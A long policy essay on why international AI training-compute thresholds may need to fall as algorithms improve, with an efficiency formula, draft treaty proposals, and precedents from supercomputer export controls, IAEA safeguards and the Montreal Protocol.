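# Lowering international compute thresholds for AI as training becomes more efficient

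## Why a limit on computing power might have to fall each year

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power above which a rule or a threat applies to an artificial intelligence (AI) project. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced reporting duties for developers who train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models above 10^25. Some proposals would forbid models above a set threshold in every country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training beyond 10^24 operations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI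 far smarter than people.

Compute thresholds are a proxy for how capable and dangerous a model is, but the relation between compute and capability keeps changing. As developers find better methods and data, they can train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold allows more capable models to fall below it each year. Both the American order and the AI Act provided for changes to their thresholds. The order, which President Trump revoked on taking office in 2025, required the Secretary of Commerce to update its technical conditions regularly. The AI Act requires the European Commission to amend its threshold when technical developments, such as improvements in algorithms, make that necessary.

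A threshold meant to track a fixed level of danger may therefore have to fall. A declining schedule is a rule that lowers the threshold over time, either by a fixed formula or by periodic decision.

### Training runs and clusters

To train a model, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) as it works through a large body of data. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

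*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the total computing used in a training run to the distance a car travels. In this comparison, a chip's speed, in FLOP per second, is the speed of the car. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one NVIDIA A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate it would need about a hundred years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is why developers use thousands of chips at once.

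Because chips differ, proposals often express speed in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of an NVIDIA H100 chip, about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision.

A government can limit the total computation a developer uses in a training run over weeks or months, or the combined speed of the chips anyone may connect, whatever they use them for. The draft treaty does both. It would allow a group of chips faster than 16 H100-equivalents (worth roughly $500,000 in 2025) only in facilities that inspectors monitor. Chips belong to the same group if they are in the same place, share a fast enough network link or work on a task together, so three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit.

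The cluster limit backs up the run limit. Inspectors cannot watch every computer, but they can try to ensure that the unwatched ones are too slow to matter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. That figure assumes the chips run continuously at full rated speed, and real training is slower.

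Rules and proposals differ on which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, the first and largest phase, because in 2024 the fine-tuning that followed usually added only about 1 percent more operations. But fine-tuning and similar improvements after pretraining can raise a model's capability as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The AI Act counts the later phases too, and the draft treaty gives them a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP.

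### Why computing and not capability

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute agrees that it would be ideal to limit what AI models can do directly. But developers learn a model's capabilities only after training it, when it may be too late to contain it. They can calculate the training compute beforehand from the model's design and the amount of data, and they have to do so anyway to budget for the run.

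Capability is also hard to measure, even after training. A test can show that a model has a dangerous skill but can hardly show that it lacks one. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the score, and a developer who wants to stay under a limit can make a model do badly on the test. Heim and Koessler note that an outsider can check how much computing was used from the number of chips and the hours they ran, without seeing the code, the data or the model. This matters a good deal between rival states, because checking capability takes much more access.

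A limit on computing power is easier to enforce because AI chips are expensive, specialized, and come from a narrow supply chain. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory onward, because a secret data center may be hard to find and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many smaller sites. However, most of the methods they review still need years of development, and they name algorithmic progress as one of the main difficulties.

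Training compute is a convenient but rough measure of danger. More compute generally makes a model better at predicting text, better prediction generally brings more capability, and more capability generally means more risk, but each of these relationships is imprecise. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute thresholds to serve only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer testing. A ban relies much more heavily on the threshold, because crossing it is itself the violation.

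A deterrence threshold might also have to fall each year. A state that crosses this kind of compute threshold can expect another state to punish it or disable the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how states might threaten each other's AI projects with sabotage, from hacking to strikes on data centers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) notes that such a standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and is able to sabotage it. Compute suits this purpose better than capability does, at least for very large projects. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a giant government compound for building superintelligence would be easy to spot by satellite, and a rival that sees it can act before the model is finished. A run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips is far less noticeable than one of 10^26 FLOP on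 100,000 chips, so lowering the threshold extends it to projects that are harder to see.

### The formula

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. Suppose a developer needs 9 × 10^24 FLOP this year to train a model that passes a certain engineering exam. Next year, with a better training method and cleaner data, another developer gets the same result with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the year after that a third needs only 10^24. The exam is equally hard each year, and the chips need not be any faster. The factor by which efficiency improves each year, here 3, is the efficiency rate, g.

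*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the usual source for a g of about 3. It uses more than 200 evaluations of language models to estimate that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved roughly every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, which gives a g of 2 to the power 12/8, or 2.8. The 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months gives a g between 5.3 and 1.8, and some later estimates of g are much higher.

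Now let C0 be the training compute that a dangerous model needs today. After one year it needs C0/g. After two years it needs a further factor of g less, which is C0/g^2, and after t years

C(t) = C0/g^t.

A cautious government would put its threshold T0 somewhat below C0, perhaps at a tenth of it. To keep the same margin, the threshold has to shrink by the same factor as the danger level:

T(t) = T0/g^t.

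The time until the threshold must be ten times lower follows by setting g^t = 10, which gives t = log 10 / log g. Because g sits in an exponent, modest disagreements about it have large effects:

| Efficiency rate g | Threshold halves every | Tenfold cut due after | A 10^26 FLOP threshold after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
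| 60 | 2.0 months | 0.56 years | 2.8 × 10^22 |

A legislature could barely keep up with the lowest of these rates by amending a statute every other year. The highest rate would make the limit out of date before most treaties could enter into force.

A government can also keep the threshold fixed and multiply each new model's training compute by the efficiency gained since a base year. The result is called the model's effective compute. If efficiency triples each year (g = 3), a run of 10^25 FLOP two years after the base year counts as 9 × 10^25. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares this to adjusting prices for inflation. Lawmakers would not have to change the threshold, but someone would still have to estimate g.

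The formula leaves out chip prices because cheaper chips do not change how many operations it takes to train a dangerous model. They do let more people afford to train one, or to reach a given threshold. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years on the chips used for machine learning. If chips improve at that pace and g is 3, the cost of training a model of fixed capability falls by a factor of about four each year.

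### What the formula takes for granted

The formula starts from C0, which nobody knows. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges this about its own numbers. It chose 10^24, well below the largest models of 2025, reasoning that a driver in fog should brake if there is a cliff somewhere ahead. A declining schedule only preserves the margin it began with, so it doesn't correct a starting limit that was too high. If the true danger level is ten times lower than negotiators believed, then at g = 3 their schedule is 2.1 years late from the first day and stays that far behind.

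C0 is also hard to find by watching smaller models, because some abilities seem to arrive suddenly. Early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way people score the tests. That may make little difference to a regulator if the main concern is whether the model gets the dangerous task right.

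The formula also assumes that efficiency improves at a steady rate. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, brought a 7.2-fold gain. At g = 3, that is nearly two years of progress from one invention. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains at 2023 levels of compute, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design to the transformer, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If progress comes in steps like these, a smooth schedule will be stricter than necessary in years of slow progress and too loose just after a breakthrough, when the limit matters most. Scher and colleagues worry about this because a jump might come with little warning.

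Finally, the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that efficiency improves more slowly for small models than for large ones, whereas a single g implies the same rate for both. For models at the level of a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, all the innovations tested together gave only about a 7.9-fold gain over the older design, far less than the estimates for large models. Models of that size are far too small to regulate, since an H100 can perform 10^15 FLOP in about a second, and it is uncertain how far the finding applies between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP, where the proposed thresholds lie. If it does apply there, the threshold would need to fall more slowly as it got lower.

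Even if all these assumptions held, the threshold might not have to fall. Heim and Koessler treat the efficiency rate as an upper limit on how fast it needs to fall. A society that gets better at defending itself against AI-assisted hacking, for example, can tolerate more capable models and might even raise the threshold. If the threshold does have to fall, it matters who sets the rate. After two years, a g of 3 gives a threshold four times as high as a g of 6, so a state with a large project under way has an incentive to argue for the smaller number.

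The formula has no lower bound. As the permitted training run shrinks, so does the size of cluster that inspectors must watch, and at g = 3 a limit of 16 H100-equivalents falls to a single chip in two and a half years. Universities, ordinary firms and small states own chips in that range. If the limit kept falling, it would reach consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor.

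## 1974 to 2016: how earlier international limits changed their numbers

Some international limits never need to change. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the cap has never changed. Limits on computers are harder to keep fixed. Late in the Cold War, the United States and its allies limited the speed of the computers that companies could sell to rival states. Governments changed this limit repeatedly over the next two decades because ordinary computers kept getting faster.

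These export ceilings are the closest precedent for a compute threshold that changes over time. The ceilings rose, whereas a threshold that tracks a fixed level of danger would have to fall as training becomes more efficient. But officials faced similar problems. They had to decide who could change the number and on what evidence, and they found that nobody could enforce a ceiling below a certain level.

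### Who set the export ceilings

In 1949 the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep Western technology from strengthening the militaries of the Soviet bloc. Its members agreed on a common list of restricted goods and could block one another's sales. According to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the American government, nearly every computer sale to a communist country needed approval from the Commerce Department until the mid-1980s. By then, manufacturers around the world were making personal computers by the million, and nobody could keep track of them. In January 1985 the department stopped controlling the first generation of these machines, including the IBM PC-XT.

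Supercomputers were still rare enough to control in 1984, when the United States and Japan, the two main countries that made them, agreed to coordinate their exports. For seven years they worked from a list of about ten named machines, adding new ones that could perform more than 100 million floating-point operations a second. The American government published no rules, and manufacturers complained that its decisions were arbitrary. After Congress required a public definition of a supercomputer in 1988, the Commerce Department proposed a threshold of 160 million operations a second, the peak speed of the 1970s Cray-1.

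In June 1990 CoCom adopted a measure that worked for all kinds of computers, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula adjusts the rate at which a computer's processors can carry out operations for the length of the numbers they handle. It depends only on hardware, so an official could calculate it without running any software. Like the H100-equivalent, MTOPS measures speed, not the total computation a job uses.

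In 1991, the United States and Japan replaced their list of machines with a single threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). (An H100 performs about five million times as many operations per second, though at lower precision.) Buyers in many countries had to accept safeguards on machines above the threshold, which could include 24-hour surveillance and checks of the computer's activity records.

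That number lasted less than three years. Workstations, which are powerful desktop computers for engineers, were already exceeding it. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, a workstation maker, an employee challenged him to raise the limit. His administration proposed 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would go no higher than 1,500. In February 1994 a new American rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS.

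CoCom broke up the same year, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to restrict. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, as much looser. Its members keep a common list of sensitive goods, but each government makes its own licensing decisions and none can veto another's sale.

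In October 1995 Clinton announced a new system, which took effect in January 1996 and sorted countries into four tiers. Sales to Western Europe and Japan needed no license, while sales to countries such as Iran and Iraq were essentially forbidden. Russia, China, India and about 50 other countries made up the third tier. Civilian buyers there could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license, but buyers with military or weapons connections needed one for computers above 2,000 MTOPS.

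At that point the President could raise a ceiling by executive decision, and the Commerce Department would publish a new rule. Congress tightened the procedure in 1997, after 17 American computers illegally reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The President now had to send Congress a report on each increase for the third tier, covering the availability of comparable computers from other countries, all the military uses of machines at the new level, and how those uses would affect national security. Exporters also had to notify the government before selling a machine above 2,000 MTOPS to third-tier countries. The President could raise that notification level, but the change took effect only six months after the report.

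| Announced or published | Ceiling | Applied to | How it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS | Definition of a supercomputer | US–Japan agreement |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Definition of a supercomputer | US–Japan agreement, then American rule |
| October 1995 | 7,000 MTOPS | Civilian buyers in third-tier countries | Presidential decision |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | Civilian buyers in third-tier countries | Presidential decision, report to Congress |
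| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | Civilian buyers in third-tier countries | Presidential decision, report to Congress |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | All buyers in third-tier countries | Presidential decision, report to Congress |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | All buyers in third-tier countries | Presidential decision, report to Congress |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | All buyers in third-tier countries | Presidential decision, report to Congress |
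| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | All buyers in third-tier countries | Wassenaar agreement, report to Congress |

Between 1991 and 2002 the number rose almost a thousandfold, nearly doubling every year.

The last row uses a new unit, weighted teraflops. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put into American law this change, which Wassenaar's members had agreed in December 2005. The unit counts only additions and multiplications of numbers with 64 bits or more, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies the speed of vector processors, the specialized kind in traditional supercomputers, by 0.9 and the speed of other processors by 0.3. A machine built from ordinary chips could therefore be three times as fast as a vector supercomputer and still count the same. The difference was deliberate, and according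 to GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers* (2006), the President told Congress that the new formula better separated special-order supercomputers from systems that anyone could buy. A government can therefore loosen a limit by changing how it measures performance, as well as by changing the number.

### The limit of controllability

Goodman and colleagues wanted to replace the bargaining between officials and manufacturers with a test that others could repeat. They argued that an export ceiling makes sense only between two levels. It has to be above the limit of controllability, the level of computing so widely available that no state can keep it from others. It also has to be below the level needed for dangerous uses, or it will allow exports of the machines it is meant to block. If the limit of controllability rises past the level needed for every dangerous use, no ceiling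 can work.

The lower end of the range depended on what makes computers hard to control. Small machines are easy to move, and owners can upgrade some models by plugging in extra processors without telling the manufacturer. A company can keep track of a dozen machines but not tens of thousands, especially if dealers sell them or the first owners resell them. Price also matters, because in 1995 many universities and corporate departments could buy a computer for less than about $500,000 out of their own budgets, so machines below that price had a much larger market. By this standard, the draft AI treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, is at the edge of what is hard to control, and well inside it after adjusting for inflation since 1995.

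Goodman and colleagues judged that a computer becomes uncontrollable about two years after it first goes on sale, when enough are in use for a second-hand market to develop. By that standard, the limit in mid-1995 was about 4,200 MTOPS. They expected it to reach about 7,600 in 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

For the upper end, they asked engineers and military users to name the smallest computer that could do their job adequately, then looked up its rating. One group of uses, including processing radar images and developing acoustic sensors, started at about 7,000 MTOPS. Another, including weather forecasting for military operations, started at about 10,000. But most uses needed far less. A country could design a basic nuclear weapon with computers that were already on sale everywhere. Even the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, was designed on a Cray supercomputer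 rated at 958 MTOPS.

In 1995, the workable range ran from about 4,200 to 7,000 MTOPS. They forecast that the lower end would pass the first group of uses within two years. The government could then raise the ceiling to protect the second group, but only by no longer protecting the first. They recommended a review at least once a year.

The study also anticipated the problem of algorithmic efficiency. The computing power needed for a particular use tends to fall as algorithms and software improve. It never rises again, because once someone has done a job on a certain computer, others can do it on a similar one. Goodman and colleagues mentioned a common claim that scientists without fast machines compensate with better methods. They thought this might be true in some cases but had no way to compare Russian or Chinese algorithms with American ones.

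In 1995 this drift mattered less than the growth in computer speed, and new uses with larger needs kept appearing. With AI it might matter more. Suppose the smallest dangerous training run needs a hundred times as much computing as the limit of controllability, the level below which computing can't be controlled. Suppose also that g is 3 and that this limit rises only as fast as computing gets cheaper, doubling every 2.1 years. For runs of the same length, the gap shrinks by a factor of about 4.2 a year and closes in a little over three years. A declining schedule could keep the threshold below the danger level until then, but it wouldn't stop the gap from closing.

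### How ordinary processors pushed the ceiling up

Officials mostly set the ceiling by looking at what manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000 they expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so they chose 28,000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), which put the new figure into effect, attributed the change to continuing technological advancement. The ceiling of 190,000 MTOPS set in January 2002 matched the rating of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. Under the limits of eight years earlier, many office computers would have needed a license for export to Russia or China.

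An automatic rule might have avoided some of this work. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested an index instead. But the government kept deciding each change separately, and Goodman and colleagues observed that it tended to delay reviews until there was considerable pressure from industry.

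The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, doubted that the government had shown these computers to be uncontrollable. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticizes the Stanford study for calling them uncontrollable without empirical evidence. The study's estimate of how many machines a company could keep track of, for example, ranged from about 200 to several thousand. GAO found that Russia and China could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from other countries without restrictions, because American companies' subsidiaries dominated the foreign market and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. The officials who chose 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers could not explain the figure, which was below the 4,000 to 5,000 that their own study had given as the limit of controllability.

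GAO also found that nobody had assessed what rival states could do with faster computers. The Stanford researchers were supposed to, but they found the government's data insufficient. The Defense Department had not done it because nobody had asked it to. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, CISAC's 1998 follow-up study, asked the American security agencies which countries could make good use of such machines and for what purposes, but received few answers. Meanwhile, the number of computer export licenses had fallen from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997.

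Critics also argued that the controls were too weak to matter, because people could connect many ordinary computers into a cluster. Goodman and colleagues had considered clusters in 1995 but did not base their limit on them. The networks between workstations were 10 to 100 times slower than the connections inside a supercomputer. Clusters worked well for jobs that could be split into independent parts, but often badly if the parts had to exchange data constantly.

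Five years later, clusters were much faster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had used readily available parts to build clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new ceiling of 28,000. An analysis from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security." GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective and that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure, partly because it did not measure how fast a computer could move data.

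However, a cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS was less useful than a supercomputer with the same rating. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. GAO objected in *Export Controls* (2002) that raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS would let countries of concern buy machines they had struggled to build themselves. GAO's later evidence therefore suggests that the old limit was still slowing these countries down, although clustering had weakened it.

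The requirement to justify each increase did little to slow the increases. In August 2000 the President's report discussed only 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers up to the new ceiling. GAO told Congress in March 2001 that the justification for 85,000 MTOPS was also inadequate, and it made the same complaint about the new ceiling of 2006. Under the law, Congress received a report on each increase but could not veto it. By January 2001 Clinton favored ending the controls altogether and kept them only because the law required it. In May 2003 the House of Representatives rejected an attempt to repeal that part of the law by 217 votes to 207.

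Manufacturers gained customers each time the export ceiling rose, and the government only had to stop requiring licenses. Lowering a compute threshold would take customers away, so manufacturers would have reason to oppose each cut. If the permitted cluster size also fell, inspectors would have to find chips that people had bought legally under the higher limit.

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

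The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. It plans its inspections around a "significant quantity," roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for processing losses. For plutonium, the agency has used a figure of 8 kilograms since the 1970s.

Cochran and Paine (1995), of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* that better weapon design called for a much lower figure than the IAEA's. Published estimates of the plutonium needed for a simple fission weapon range from 1 to 8 kilograms, depending mainly on the designers' expertise. The IAEA's figure is at the top of that range, so it best fits the least skilled designers. Skill reduces the plutonium a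 weapon needs, much as algorithmic efficiency reduces the computing a model needs.

The agency meant a significant quantity to be a planning figure, not the least material that could make a bomb. But the minimum matters if the purpose is to notice a diversion before a state has enough for one weapon. Other analysts were still making this objection in 2012, and the figure is still 8 kilograms.

The International Atomic Energy Agency could have changed its significant quantity for plutonium, 8 kilograms, without a new treaty, because the number is not in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a lower figure would have meant more inspections and made some plants look impossible to safeguard. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure its output to within 1 percent, its accounts could be off by 80 kilograms. That is ten significant quantities at the 8-kilogram figure,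 and it would be eighty if the figure were 1 kilogram.

Outdated ceilings cost American computer makers sales, so they had a strong reason to complain, but no industry stood to gain from a stricter plutonium standard. A compute threshold could also get stuck if better algorithms make it too high, because developers will have little reason to ask for a lower one.

### A vote to tighten the ozone limits

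States have sometimes agreed to keep lowering a limit. The 1987 *Montreal Protocol* originally required industrialized countries to cut production and consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer, to 50 percent of 1986 levels by the end of the century. Its negotiators expected the science to change, so they included a way to tighten the limits without writing a new treaty.

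The parties to the *Montreal Protocol* can adjust its limits on the basis of regular scientific, technical and economic assessments. The secretariat must send out any proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must first try to reach a consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide. At first, that majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which gave the largest consumers a great deal of power. The London Amendment of 1990, as published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), replaced this condition with a requirement that the two-thirds include a majority of the developing countries that vote and a majority of the other countries that vote.

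An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol binds every party, including those that voted against it, whereas an ordinary treaty amendment binds only the states that ratify it. According to the parties' *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, an adjustment takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice, unless they decide otherwise.

In December 1995, the parties to the Montreal Protocol lowered a limit by changing just a few words of the treaty. The limit applied to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), less harmful chemicals that many companies had adopted in place of CFCs. The treaty had limited each industrialized country to the amount of HCFCs it used in 1989 plus 3.1 percent of the CFCs it used that year. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaced "three point one" with "two point eight."

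The procedure is quick for a treaty but slow relative to AI progress. The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed on the first set of adjustments in London on June 29, 1990, and it came into force on March 7, 1991 (*Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). Including the six months' notice before the meeting, a change on that timetable takes about 14 months. If g is 3, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 3.7 in that time. Negotiators could vote on several years of cuts at once, but they would then have to rely on a forecast of g.

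The adjustment procedure covers only chemicals already under control. The parties needed an amendment to add hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a later group of substitutes that warm the climate. They agreed on one in Kigali in 2016. It requires industrialized countries to cut HFC consumption by 85 percent by 2036, and developing countries to cut it by 80 to 85 percent by the mid-2040s.

The ozone limits could fall partly because the treaty had an agreed procedure for lowering them and partly because industry could accept the result. Companies could sell other chemicals instead, often at little extra cost, and people could keep their refrigerators. The treaty's Multilateral Fund helped developing countries pay for the switch. By contrast, market pressure had pushed the computer ceiling up, and the IAEA's figure stayed the same because changing it would have been costly and nobody had to. A compute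 treaty could copy the ozone procedure, but the nearest substitute for computing power is a better algorithm, which would let developers build the same dangerous model under a lower limit.

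## 2023 to 2024: the first proposals for a falling ceiling, and the case against an automatic one

In March 2023, an open letter called on AI developers to pause, for at least six months, the training of any system more powerful than OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In TIME on March 29, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. Export ceilings for computers had risen for two decades, but Yudkowsky proposed a ceiling that would fall. He wrote that governments should limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system and "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more ..."

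Yudkowsky did not say where the ceiling should start, how fast it should fall or who should decide. He thought that nobody could calculate in advance which level of AI would be dangerous, and that a laboratory might pass it without noticing. He was much more specific about enforcement, and wanted governments to shut down the large clusters, track every AI chip sold, and make no exceptions for themselves or their militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he thought the members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

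The plan therefore combined a falling threshold with a threat of force. In notes he added over the next two days, Yudkowsky argued that countries should make clear well in advance what would lead them to attack. If Russia, for example, expected the members to back down when it threatened nuclear retaliation, it might build a prohibited cluster and start a war that nobody wanted. A falling ceiling makes this warning harder to give, because the members would have to announce each new number, and a cluster that was too small to attack one year might be a target the next.

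Yudkowsky's precedent was Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and better algorithms can make a computing cluster more dangerous but not a reactor. Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

### A draft treaty with two thresholds

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) is a draft treaty with a falling compute ceiling. Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, wrote it with Akash Wasil. States would ban AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Between a Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP and that limit, developers could go ahead only if they showed that they were following safeguards such as outside audits. One H100 running at full rated speed would reach 10^21 FLOP in about 12 days, so the rules could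 apply to a small university group from the start.

In the companion paper *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) describes 10^24 FLOP as around the size of ChatGPT. To justify the number, he cites a 1998 forecast that computers would match the human brain in the 2020s, GPT-4's 90th-percentile score on the American bar exam, and predictions by leaders of AI companies that human-level AI might be only a few years away. He adds that the vast majority of AI development needs far less compute. These may be good reasons for a ceiling, but they do not show that it should be 10^24 rather than 10^23 or 10^25. GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so its exam results are weak evidence of what a model trained with 10^24 could do.

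The draft treaty defines an algorithmic improvement as an advance in AI methods that either reduces the computing, data, time or money needed to develop advanced systems or makes AI more capable, so cheaper chips do not count. No article specifies how large an improvement must be before the ceiling has to fall, or how far it should fall. The states would only acknowledge that dangerous AI will need less computing over time because of better algorithms and other discoveries, such as new prompting techniques (ways of wording a request that get more out of a finished model).

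Each cut would also affect existing models, because the draft bans possessing and using a system above the ceiling as well as developing one. If g is 3 and the parties lower the ceiling to match, a model trained legally with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would be over the limit a year later. If its maker had released the parameters for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023, nobody could recall all the copies.

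The draft also defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers had already moved much of their training to shorter numbers to save time. Read literally, the draft would not count that work toward the limit. Heim and Koessler recommend that laws refer only to "operations," so that a threshold still works if developers change the kind of arithmetic they use.

Under the draft, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold, but an international agency, which they would still have to negotiate, would adjust both thresholds. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the draft has no voting rule for adjustments and no date for them to take effect. Even if the parties agreed on a full correction every year, the ceiling just before each meeting would be three times too high if g is 3, and six times too high if g is 6.

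In *Taking control*, Miotti proposes that a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, set and update the compute ceiling. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks.) MAGIC would be the world's only laboratory for the most advanced AI, and only it could exceed the ceiling. Yudkowsky wanted no exceptions. A state with little influence in MAGIC might suspect other states of lowering the ceiling to protect their lead, even if they were only responding to evidence that algorithms had improved.

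The draft treaty contains no threat of airstrikes. States would report suspected violations to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a response. *Taking control* also suggests sanctions on countries that do not join and controls on exports of advanced chips to them.

Anthony Aguirre's *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* also proposed hard caps in 2023. These would cover the computing used to run models as well as to train them. Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

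The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft treaty used the figure of 10^24 again. If g was 3 in the two years between the drafts, that figure allowed nine times as much effective compute as it had in the earlier draft.

### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

Training an AI model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper, but only part of the saving is a reason to lower a compute threshold. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of a program that labels photographs. Training one to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of test images, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Some of the saving came from chips that did more operations per dollar, and some from algorithms that needed fewer operations.

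Pilz and colleagues write this as two steps. A developer invests i dollars, which buy b operations at the current price of computing:

b = f_h(i).

The operations then produce a model with performance p, which depends on the quality of the algorithms:

p = f_a(b).

Together these give p = f_a(f_h(i)). Better hardware improves f_h and better algorithms improve f_a, and a developer with a fixed budget benefits equally from either. But a compute threshold limits b, so only better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

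Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of any such improvement, a distinction they adapted from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), by Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance, because it costs less. The performance effect is that each developer can reach a higher level for the same money. The largest investors therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, and smaller ones reproduce them later.

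For example, suppose a dangerous capability needs 4 × 10^26 FLOP today. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million in 2024, so the capability would cost about $280 million. Suppose also that three developers have fixed budgets well below that. Let g be 3 and the amount of computing a dollar buys double every 2.1 years.

| Developer | Budget per training run | Compute it buys today | Reaches the capability after | Compute needed by then |
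|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company | $70 million | 10^26 FLOP | 1.0 years | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Ordinary firm | $700,000 | 10^24 FLOP | 4.2 years | 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| University group | $7,000 | 10^22 FLOP | 7.4 years | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP |

A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would stop the leading company but not the other two. To stop all three, the threshold would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP within seven and a half years. By then, the authorities would have to police anyone who could spend $7,000 on training a model.

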